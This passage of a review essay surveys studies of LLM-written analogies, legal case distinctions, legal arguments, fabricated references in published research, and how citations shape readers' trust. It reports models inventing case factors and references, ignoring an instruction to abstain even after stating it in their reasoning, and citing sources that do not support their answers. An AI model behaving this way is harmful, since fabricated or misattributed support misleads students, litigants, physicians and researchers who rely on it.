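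Neither test requires a model to know much about the world. A letter puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but comparing a hoist with a bottle of ginger beer in a negligence case requires knowing that the chance to inspect a product can affect liability.

### Analogies for school science

Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, had GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded, explain ten concepts from Chinese high school physics and biology. It wrote three analogies for each. Three of the researchers checked all 30 and judged 16 to be correct. They sorted the errors in the rest into four types, and some analogies had more than one:

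- *Analogy object paradox* (27 percent of the 30): the objects in the analogy defy physical laws or common sense.
- *Inappropriate analogy* (23 percent): the analogy misrepresents the concept and could cause a misconception.
- *Object confusion* (23 percent): the same object plays different roles in different places.
- *Logical contradiction* (3 percent): the text contradicts itself.

Only the second type clearly fits the definition of a misaligned analogy. It affected about seven of the 30, so the 14 faulty analogies shouldn't all count as misaligned.

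Shao and colleagues then added four rules to the prompt, including one against forcing similarities that don't exist. The number of correct analogies stayed at 16 of 30. Next they asked GPT-4o to pick the best of its three analogies for each concept, and six of its ten choices were correct. Random picks would have included 5.3 correct ones on average, so the model was barely better than chance at picking correct analogies. All five of its biology choices were correct, but only one of its five physics choices was. Three of the other physics choices had errors, and the fourth was an example rather than an analogy.

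To find out whether the analogies helped anyone learn, the researchers gave 49 students a test of 20 multiple-choice questions on four concepts they hadn't studied. One group had only textbook explanations, and the other also had GPT-4o's analogies. The two biology analogies, for blood sugar regulation and the immune response, were correct. In physics, the analogy for wave-particle duality was correct but relied on imaginary objects, and the one for nuclear fission and fusion was wrong. Five students skipped too many questions, which left 44 valid papers, 22 from each group.

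Students with analogies did better in biology (p = 0.042, meaning that if the analogies had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4 percent of the time), but there was no detectable difference in physics. The biology result is fairly weak evidence because a standard correction for testing two subjects would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which the result would miss.

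The test also can't show that analogies suit biology better than physics. One of the two physics analogies was wrong, and students got more of the physics questions right overall, which left less room for improvement. In interviews, students said the physics explanations were short enough to understand without help, while the analogies gave them an overview of the long biology ones.

Even a correct analogy could mislead students by leaving something out. The textbook explained that cells such as B cells recognize antigens, the substances that trigger an immune response, and that plasma cells eliminate antigens by releasing antibodies. The analogy included only the plasma cells' role. Students who had the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower on one question, a gap of about six students, and their wrong answers suggest that some thought plasma cells recognize antigens. Two of the four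 students interviewed from this group said they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. The omission probably caused some of these mistakes, although a gap on one question out of 20 could be partly chance.

The analogies raised students' confidence in both subjects, even though their physics answers were no better. Within each group, confidence had almost no relation to accuracy.

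### What the teachers changed

In the second part of the study, teachers reviewed the analogies before students saw them. For a week, a physics teacher and a biology teacher each taught two classes of 25, using GPT-4o's analogies in one class and their usual methods in the other. The physics teacher used two of the four analogies available, and the biology teacher used four of nine. They rewrote three of those six.

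Some changes made the analogies more familiar or realistic. The physics teacher replaced jigsaw puzzle pieces with pixels on a screen, because students see screens more often. GPT-4o had compared antibodies to security guards who eliminate intruders, and the biology teacher changed "eliminate" to "capture". The same teacher rejected an analogy that compared catalysis, which is another function of proteins, to a high-speed elevator. Elevators carry things, so students might have confused catalysis with transport.

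The biology teacher also improved on an analogy for how amino acids join into a chain, losing a water molecule at each link. GPT-4o had compared this to combining building materials, which has no counterpart for the water. The teacher thought this comparison missed the essence of the reaction and suggested knocking down the walls between classrooms instead. Joining three classrooms removes two walls, just as joining three amino acids removes two water molecules.

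Before the lessons, the physics teacher had also explained that the fission analogy was flawed because GPT-4o had tried to match every feature of the concept. Falling dominoes are a good comparison for a chain reaction, but the conversion of mass into energy has no everyday counterpart. Both teachers preferred to use an analogy for one aspect of a concept and teach the rest directly.

The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20 percent higher on a ten-question homework assignment. The biology teacher said the students given analogies were better at summarizing what proteins do, but saw no clear difference on simpler material. These results are only suggestive, because both teachers knew which class had the analogies and the researchers ran no statistical test on the homework. They are consistent with the earlier test, in which students had no teacher to catch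 an error or omission.

There is some evidence that later models still write analogies that sound better than they are. *Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026) tested 12 models, many of them small or inexpensive. In one task, the models had to match the parts of two systems. For breathing and an engine, for example, oxygen corresponds to fuel, the lungs to the combustion chamber, and the breathing muscles to the piston. The best model, Grok-4-Fast, matched every part correctly in 78 percent of the analogies, compared with 62 percent for GPT-4 in an earlier study and 86 percent for people.

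The models did less well when they had to propose their own sources. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these analogies from 1 to 3, and on average they scored 2.46 for making intuitive sense but 1.84 for having parts that correspond. The second score is less reliable, because seven graduate students who graded a sample agreed least, both with one another and with Claude, on whether the parts corresponded.

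### Finding the differences that matter

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on their rules for distinctions, using invented trade-secret cases. Each case was a list of four factors, and a program worked out the correct answers. Each of the three tasks used 253 pairs of cases. The models had to list every distinction between a new case and a precedent in the first task, analyze whether a lawyer could emphasize or downplay a given distinction in the second, and find all the significant distinctions in the third.

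The last column below, which isn't from the study, shows how often a model would get four distinctions right in a row if it judged each one as accurately as in the second task.

| Model | Listing distinctions | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant ones | Four correct judgments in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% | about 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% | about 54% |
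| Qwen3, reasoning version | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% | about 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% | about 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% | about 18% |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 100% | 30.04% | 0% | about 1% |

Scores on the third task are low partly because of how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right set of distinctions, so a model that found three out of four scored the same as one that found none. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the models had to assess four distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92.09 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right about 72 percent of the time (0.9209⁴).

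For the reasoning version of Qwen3, this calculation explains nearly all of the drop. GPT-5 did far worse than the calculation predicts, perhaps because it made more mistakes when it had to analyze several distinctions at once. The cases may also have been harder, since the researchers generated separate ones for each task.

In the printed example, gpt-oss-120b missed one connection between two cases, which was enough to make its whole answer wrong. The defendant had won the precedent. In the new case, the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's, which favors the plaintiff, and the model called this a significant distinction. But in the precedent, the defendant had used invasive techniques to get the plaintiff's information, which favored the plaintiff on the same legal issue. The defendant in the new case could therefore downplay the difference.

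Models often wrote more reasoning when they got the answer wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models overthink. But harder questions would produce the same pattern, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens when it was wrong.

The perfect scores on the first task show only that the models can compare two short lists of labeled factors. A lawyer must first find those factors in a client's story and a court's opinion. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, detected all 26 standard trade-secret factors in the internal activity of three small models as they processed short passages. But individual words and word pairs predicted the factors almost as well, so their result is little evidence that the models can pick out legally important facts in a real case.

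### When no precedent fits

Sometimes no available precedent helps, and the right response is to say so. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, several of the same researchers (Zhang, Gray and colleagues) tested this in 2025 by having eight models write a legal argument in three steps. The plaintiff cites a precedent that shares helpful factors with the new case. The defendant distinguishes it and cites another as a counterexample, and the plaintiff then distinguishes the counterexample. Each case had about 12 factors, and each of the three tests used 30 sets of cases. GPT-4.1 extracted the factors from the finished arguments so that the researchers could compare them with those in the cases.

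In the two tests where a sound argument was possible, the models invented between 0.4 and 9.7 factors for every 100 in the case materials. In one example, GPT-4o wrote that the defendant in a precedent had known the information was confidential, but that case's factors did not include this. An error like this adds a false similarity between the cases.

These rates make models that mention few factors look better, because the denominator is the number of factors available rather than the number mentioned. For every 100 factors available on the first test, GPT-4o mini correctly used only 42 and invented about 3, so roughly 7 percent of the factors it mentioned were false.

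The models correctly used between 42 and 85 percent of the available factors, and GPT-4o used the largest share. Some omissions weakened the argument. Llama 3 8B, for instance, left out that a former employee had brought product information to the defendant in both the new case and the precedent. But a good lawyer may leave out minor points on purpose, so using every factor isn't always best.

In the third test, the new case shared no factors with either precedent, and the models were instructed to say so and stop. GPT-4o did this in 26 of 30 cases, QwQ-32B in 17, Llama 4 Maverick in 15, a DeepSeek model in seven and Llama 3 70B in one. The other three models never did. In one case, the DeepSeek model's reasoning included the rule to stop if there were no common factors, but it then answered that the cases shared two.

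Most of the factors in these arguments were real, so someone who checked the facts of each case would have found few mistakes, even though the precedents did not support the argument. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But current models still differ greatly in how often they guess at facts, so some may still argue from a comparison that has no basis.

### Analogies that suggest experiments

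An unreliable analogy can still be useful if someone tests the idea it suggests, as Franklin proposed to do with lightning. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to look for new approaches to biomedical problems. A model first identified the objects in a problem and the relations between them. It then described a problem from another field that shared some of these relations, and searched for methods that might transfer.

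A model acting as judge rated 50 to 69 percent of the analogy-based proposals as novel, depending on which model wrote them. It rated 22 to 38 percent as novel when the prompt asked for ideas from other fields without an explicit analogy, and less than 10 percent when the prompt simply asked for solutions. Human raters found the analogy-based proposal more novel than one from the prompt for ideas from other fields in 78 percent of comparisons. They considered the analogy-based proposal a reasonable approach 67 percent of the time.

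The researchers then built one promising proposal for each of four problems:

- *Predicting how cells respond to a treatment or other disturbance.* Existing methods tended to predict the average response and miss the variation. The analogy compared cells to consumers, who react differently to the same economic policy, and led to a statistical method that treats a population as a mixture of groups. Combined with an existing model, it reduced the mismatch between predicted and actual distributions from 1.65 to 0.13.
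- *Detecting communication between cells.* The analogy was a radio receiver picking out a signal from background noise. The resulting method beat all 14 established ones on one of two measures.
- *Measuring how the two halves of a mouse's brain interact.* An analogy with traffic in a communication network led to a method whose results correlated at 0.73 with those of the published approach.
- *Predicting the properties of short strands of genetic material used as drugs.* In chess, a piece's value depends on where it stands, and the effect of a pattern in a strand also depends on its position. A scoring table borrowed from chess programs improved a simple model on five of six datasets with one way of dividing the data and on all six with another.

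These results show that current models can find useful comparisons between distant fields, but not that analogies lead to better methods than other prompts do, because the researchers built only analogy-based proposals and compared them with published methods. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that not every analogy leads to a feasible solution.

The scientists could measure whether each borrowed method worked, so they didn't have to trust the analogy. A worker who sues because a chatbot compared his case to *Donoghue* can't test the comparison that way before he goes to court. The study is the closest of these to expert use, but it covers only four problems, and the team that designed the technique also built the methods.

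## Invented references in published research

Invented references are much easier to count than misaligned analogies, and in 2026 several teams checked the reference lists of anywhere from hundreds to millions of papers. Unlike tests of how often chatbots invent references, these audits measure how many invented references remain after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove them.

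### Counting the excess

The broadest audit is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a 10 percent sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

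The team searched for each reference's title in four stages:

1. Software extracted each title and looked for a similar one in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1 percent of the references.
2. A language model removed references to things that are not academic works, which left 2.33 percent unmatched.
3. The model extracted the remaining titles again, in case the software had garbled them, and a second search left 1.54 percent.
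4. The software looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if there was a clearly matching record, or if several papers cited a work with that title.

Some references that failed all four stages were real, but the databases lacked the work or the software misread the title. Such failures also happened before chatbots, at a fairly steady rate until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the old rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. If 1.0 percent of references had gone unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.4 percent did afterwards, the estimate would be 0.4 percent. This method estimates how many references in a collection are invented but does not identify which ones.

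| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team projected 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025, assuming that the trends continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, so the projection depends heavily on that collection's baseline. If the baseline were wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, the August total would change by about 3,000.

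Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they allowed small errors in titles and ignored errors in all other details. But the estimate could be too high if something besides AI made references harder to match after 2022, such as less complete database coverage of recent work. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the hallucination rate across arXiv's subfields correlated at 0.44 with the estimated use of language models in abstracts, and papers with stronger signs of AI writing had higher rates.

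### Who cites them and who gets the credit

The invented references behind these numbers are mostly spread across many papers, rather than concentrated in a few with wholly invented bibliographies. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. SSRN is a partial exception, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points. Usually, the author seems to have accepted a chatbot's list of mostly real references without checking them all.

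The team couldn't tell which unmatched references were invented, so to find out who these authors are, it gave each unmatched reference a probability p of being hallucinated and a probability q = 1 − p of being an ordinary failure. For example, if twice as many references went unmatched in some month as before ChatGPT, each unmatched reference from that month would have about an even chance of being hallucinated. The team then used a regression to estimate how the authors' characteristics varied with p, separately from q.

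Small teams had higher rates of hallucinated references than large ones. Last authors on papers with hallucinated references had also published much less before 2023 than last authors on other papers from the same time and field. The gap was 62 percent on arXiv, 63 percent on bioRxiv, 73 percent on SSRN and 27 percent in PubMed Central. By 2025 it had largely closed, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may help inexperienced or careless researchers produce many inaccurate papers. The comparison doesn't establish this, because researchers early in their careers tend to increase their output anyway.

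The names in invented references were 22.2 percent less likely than those in real ones to match any existing author. The authors who did match tended to be prominent, with 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than authors in comparable real references. Men's names were also somewhat more common. Invented references therefore seem to add to what Merton called the Matthew effect, though the papers they credit to prominent researchers don't exist.

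The real references in the same papers also skewed toward prominent authors. This fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1's recall was best for heavily cited papers. If models recommended many of those real references, the real ones probably shift far more credit than the invented ones do.

### What moderators and journals let through

Volunteers and software screen submissions to arXiv but don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found a hallucination rate of 2.2 percent by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators were evidently rejecting weak papers that also had bad references, but an estimated 78.8 percent of nonexistent references still got through.

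The team also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. The comparison leaves out every paper that journals rejected, so journals may stop more than 15 percent of invented references. Naddaf and Quill spoke to an editor of a political economy journal who had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. The head of Grounded AI, a company that sells checking software to publishers, told them that the software flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in publications. Journals may stop many papers with invented references, but they seldom correct the reference lists of the papers they accept.

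A journal's prestige is only a rough guide to its rate of invented references. In PubMed Central, the tenth of journals with the lowest impact had the highest rates and the tenth with the highest impact had the lowest, but there was no clear trend in between.

### Confirming them one at a time

The second large audit followed a near miss. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that an AI tool inserted an invented source into a paper by Maxim Topaz, who also led the test of 26 models described earlier. Topaz had used the tool to polish his writing and did not notice the invented source, but a journal queried it.

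In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million open-access papers published in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed number. Software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its number and flagged mismatches. Filters and a language model removed mismatches caused by formatting problems or loosely worded titles, and the software searched four databases for the remaining references. The team counted a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of the four databases.

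The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. A blind check of 500 entries put the system's precision at 91 percent, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged as fabricated was not. The check didn't measure how many fabrications the system missed.

At least one fabricated reference appeared in 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023, 1 in 458 from 2025, and 1 in 277 from the part of 2026 that the audit covered. As in the other audit, most affected papers had only one or two fabrications. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes some worse cases from the letter. In a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were fabricated. Eleven papers in one surgical journal had the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and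 gut microbes. The team saw this as a sign of a *paper mill*, a business that sells fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts.

In both audits, invented references rose most steeply from about mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues point to the time journals take to publish, typically 100 to 200 days. This delay can't be the whole explanation, because preprints appear almost at once and their rates rose at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that researchers had started using AI tools that search the web and compile citations. The tests described earlier suggest that searching reduces invented references, but people who let a tool compile their whole bibliography may also check less of it.

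### Why the two rates differ

The *Lancet* team found 4,046 fabricated references, about 0.004 percent of those it checked. Zhao and colleagues report a rate of 0.27 percent for PubMed Central, about 65 times as high.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different periods. The first averages more than three years, including 2023, when fabricated references were rare, and the second is for August 2025. For the last quarter of 2025, the *Lancet* team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked about 39 references per paper, so the rate was roughly 0.013 percent of references. The other audit's rate is still about 20 times as high.

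The *Lancet* team checked only references with PubMed numbers, which probably explains much of the rest. An invented paper has no PubMed number, so the team could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's number or a made-up one. The team describes the 23 percent of references it left out as mostly websites, books and other works that PubMed doesn't index. But if just over 1 percent of those were invented, they would account for the entire 0.27 percent.

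The two audits also classify reworded titles differently. The *Lancet* letter gives the example of "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", evidently a loose version of a real paper's much longer title. The team called this an error, not a fabrication. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, a title this far from the original could go unmatched and add to the excess. Some of the references they counted as hallucinated are therefore probably altered rather than fabricated, although the Google Scholar search would have matched some altered titles to the real papers.

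Finally, the *Lancet* team counted only references that failed all of its checks, and each check may have missed some fabrications. Estimating an excess doesn't require proof about any single reference, so the estimate can include cases that nobody could confirm. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits and notes that neither proves that a language model produced any particular reference.

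*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), a much smaller audit, offers a rough test of these explanations. It checked references with and without identifiers in 50 arXiv surveys of research on language models, and reviewed the doubtful ones individually. Thirteen of 9,012 references (0.14 percent) were fabricated, about a third of Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv. That gap is much smaller than the one in PubMed Central, which suggests that the missing identifiers matter more than the need for confirmation. The evidence is thin, though, because two surveys contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references.

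İlter's first version, published in January 2026, reported that 17 percent of references did not lead to a source. İlter had extracted the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look false, and the extraction found no references in 16 of the 50 papers. İlter later traced 731 of the 939 supposedly nonexistent references to the papers' source files, and none was fabricated. An audit that counts only the excess over a baseline is less vulnerable to this mistake, because the baseline already includes misreadings that occur at a constant rate.

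For biomedical papers, the *Lancet* rate is best treated as a minimum. The true rate is probably closer to Zhao and colleagues' estimate, but somewhat below it if altered references account for much of the excess.

### Conference papers

Xu and colleagues, whose test of 13 models is described earlier, also checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530, which 16 people spent about a month reviewing by hand. More than half were valid, 490 were not academic works, and 739 were invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 were to real works but had seriously wrong details.

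Between 0.76 and 0.98 percent of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, and 1.61 percent did in 2025. If the earlier average of 0.89 percent reflects ordinary carelessness, more than half of the affected papers in 2025 might have had a bad reference even without language models. For example, a security paper published in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper.

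Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a sharper rise at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. They used software to search 17,842 papers for references to conference papers or preprints whose titles it could not match. They checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first confirmed case in each paper. Affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28 percent) to 275 in 2025 (2.59 percent). At EMNLP, the last of the three held in 2025, the share was 3.7 percent. These figures are lower bounds because the search covered only some references.

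*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) found no invented references in the 2021 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences, but 38 in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) looked for them in papers on computing education, and *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) in papers from four conferences, including the AI conference NeurIPS. Naddaf and Quill used Grounded AI's software to scan about 4,000 publications from five large publishers, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and confirmed invalid references in 65. If 65 in every 4,000 of the year's scholarly publications had invalid references, more than 110,000 would be affected.

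| Papers | Audit | What counts | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, 2025 | Topaz and colleagues | Invented work, on a reference with a PubMed number | 0.22% |
| Five large publishers, 2025 | Naddaf and Quill | Work that doesn't seem to exist | At least 1.6% |
| AI and security, 2025 | Xu and colleagues | Untraceable work or seriously wrong details | 1.61% |
| Computing education conference, 2026 | *Testing Our Foundations* | Reference with fabricated information | 2.3% |
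| Language processing, 2025 | Sakai and colleagues | Untraceable work, or at least two key details wrong | 2.59% |
| Supercomputing, 2025 | Bienz and colleagues | Title that doesn't exist at the cited place | 3.7% |
| NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Russinovich and colleagues | Two or more references to nonexistent works or with largely wrong authors | About 5% |

The table can't show which fields have the worst problem, because the definitions and search methods differ too much. Even counts of the same conference differ widely. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the company GPTZero found confirmed hallucinations in 51 of 4,841 NeurIPS papers from 2025, or about 1 percent. Russinovich and colleagues' figure for that year's conference is about five times as high, even though it leaves out papers with only one bad reference.

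Comparisons over time are more reliable when the method stays the same, and they all show that invented references are becoming more common. In the Netherlands, the share of articles containing them has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT arrived, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026).

Better models may reverse the trend. Bienz and colleagues expect wholly invented references to disappear, because they couldn't get ChatGPT 5 to produce one. Published research doesn't show this yet, but papers that came out in early 2026 were mostly written with models from 2025 or earlier.

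### Invented works in the indexes

Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so an invented work can get its own entry. Sakai and colleagues found such an entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a paper at ACL 2024. The conference published no such paper, yet other papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues report that entries of this kind have increased steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) describes a preliminary study of a related problem. The study found 1,655 records crediting academic works to authors who apparently don't exist.

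An entry without a publication doesn't prove that AI was involved. Xu and colleagues found an entry for a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips, and they suspect that it refers to an internal or restricted document. In the 26-model test, the titles that models invented for the same passages were mostly quite different, so an invented title that appears in two papers probably wasn't invented separately for each. This gives some reason to think that authors copy invented references from indexes or from one another.

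Researchers certainly copy ordinary errors this way. Sixteen papers in Xu and colleagues' collection cite AugMix, a well-known work on image recognition, under the same wrong title. The mistake may have started with the "cite" button on OpenReview, which hosts conference papers. In the team's survey, 72.6 percent of researchers said they mainly used Google Scholar's cite button to prepare references. Sakai and colleagues therefore warn that an author whose paper contains an invented reference may never have used a chatbot.

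An invented reference can even lead to an actual document. Bienz and colleagues could find one cited title only on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload papers. The document had empty figures and bullet points instead of paragraphs, and someone had uploaded it on the day the citing paper was due.

Copying also makes invented references harder to count. In the last stage of their search, Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so an invented reference that had been copied often enough could be counted as a real work.

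Language models train on many of the same open-access papers, and Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn the invented references in them. This effect has not yet been observed, and none of these audits traced a model's output to a fake reference in its training text. The risk is probably greatest for the few invented references that many papers repeat, because a model is unlikely to memorize a title it has seen once or twice. Tools that fetch references directly from indexes could pick up a false entry without any training, and Sakai and colleagues worry that automated research systems will spread such entries faster than people do.

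Topaz worries most about medicine, where trials feed into reviews, reviews into guidelines, and guidelines into treatment. He told Bove that articles from paper mills have already reached systematic reviews behind clinical guidelines. Unlike invented references, those articles exist, even if their findings are unreliable. Researchers who pool trial data need each trial's results, so they should notice when a trial has no report. An invented trial is more likely to influence a guideline if the guideline's writers take a claim from a review article without looking up the source. In the *Lancet* audit, the fabrication rate was 57 percent higher in review articles than in other papers.

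## What readers trust

Trust is a reader's attitude toward a source, and trustworthiness is how much the source deserves that trust. The two can change separately. If a developer only adds a list of references to a chatbot's answers, readers may trust the answers more even though they are no more accurate.

Trusting false support can harm readers, as when the injured worker sues because of *Pellow*, but so can losing trust in sound support. If the worker finds out that *Pellow* is invented, he may decide that every case a chatbot cites is worthless. If the chatbot then cites *Farr*, which is real and counts against him, he may ignore it and sue anyway.

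Lower trust can therefore be an improvement. Suppose six of a chatbot's ten references are real, and a reader expects nine to be. If a bad experience lowers that expectation to six, the reader trusts the chatbot less and is now right, but a drop to one would leave the reader further off than before. Even a reader who correctly expects six still has to check which references are real.

Surveys of trust can't settle whether people trust models too much or too little. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that people generally trusted information from language models less than experts or online search, but more than newspapers and television. Regular users trusted it most. They may have learned from experience that the models are reliable, or people who already trust the models may use them more. (Whether anyone can be justified in taking a model's word, as people take a witness's,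 is a separate question.)

Experiments can show what raises or lowers trust. Most have studied citations, but some have tested analogies. GPT-4o's analogies raised students' confidence without improving their physics answers.

### Relevant and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each type ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and the participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations came from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, but some participants were instead shown citations from other people's questions. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed its web address only when the participant moved the mouse over it.

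Answers without citations were rated 7.73 on average, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised the rating by 0.394 points, and that using random citations instead of relevant ones lowered it by 0.268.

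The paper concludes that even random citations raise trust, but on these figures they added only about 0.13 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

The 0.268-point penalty is also odd. Random and relevant citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, and participants did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Looking at the addresses would have to lower the ratings of those 193 answers by nearly 3 points to explain the whole penalty. Their average rating was much too high for that, so the penalty probably comes largely from differences between the people in the two groups. The experiment is good evidence that citations raise trust among people who mostly don't look at them, but much weaker evidence of how people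 react when they do.

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. When they checked random citations, their average rating was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations (p = 0.38). This comparison could have missed a moderate difference because it used only some of the 193 checked answers; the others had relevant citations.

Participants chose which answers to check, and their doubts may have come first, so these results don't show that checking removes undeserved trust. Someone who finds an answer suspicious is more likely to look at its source and to give it a low rating. Ding and colleagues predicted this link from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust as the opposite of monitoring. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't supervise the repair. Wary people may also check more often and give lower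 ratings in general. To find out whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would have to randomly assign people to check or not.

### One bad link among several

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the subject. In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw the answers without references, another with clickable references, and others with different additions or in an ordinary search format. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the average of the five ratings was the measure of trust.

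References raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect that may add up over many searches. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries and found that AI search expanded rapidly worldwide between 2024 and 2025.

Li and Aral also gave the reference group some answers with an invalid link, which was either broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was only 0.021 points lower, which was not significant. The margin of error makes a drop of more than about 0.05 points unlikely. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid, but they replaced only one link in each answer, so a participant who opened a different link would have found nothing wrong. An answer with only broken links might have been trusted less.

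Li and Aral found their clearest example of false support by accident. Google's answer on how governments fight inflation recommended more public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". They left this answer out of their comparison of valid and invalid links because it had no valid version, but they compared it with and without its references. The references significantly raised trust in the answer, even though the article's title alone should have made readers suspicious.

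Lower trust may have been an improvement in another part of the experiment. Some participants saw answers with color highlighting, in which orange marked statements that Google Search had contradicted or failed to confirm. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. Li and Aral had chosen the orange statements because they found conflicting evidence online, so readers had good reason to doubt them. However, the ratings covered whole answers, so they don't show whether readers doubted the orange statements in particular.

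### Physicians who read the sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts who have to read the sources do better. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from CORA, a system that retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook before answering. The physicians saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They had to judge whether each passage supported the answer before keeping or changing their own.

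CORA helped overall, raising the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the cases in which only one of the two, CORA or the physician, was initially right.

| Situation | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
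| CORA wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When CORA was right, they rejected its answer in 28 of 121 cases even though they thought a citation supported it. They also rejected 33 of 50 correct answers for which they saw no support, which is easier to defend.

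No passage could have established a wrong answer, so in those 15 cases the physicians misjudged an unsupported citation they had just been asked to assess. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the evidence to settle the question. A reader who has to decide quickly may mistake a passage on the right topic for one that contains the evidence.

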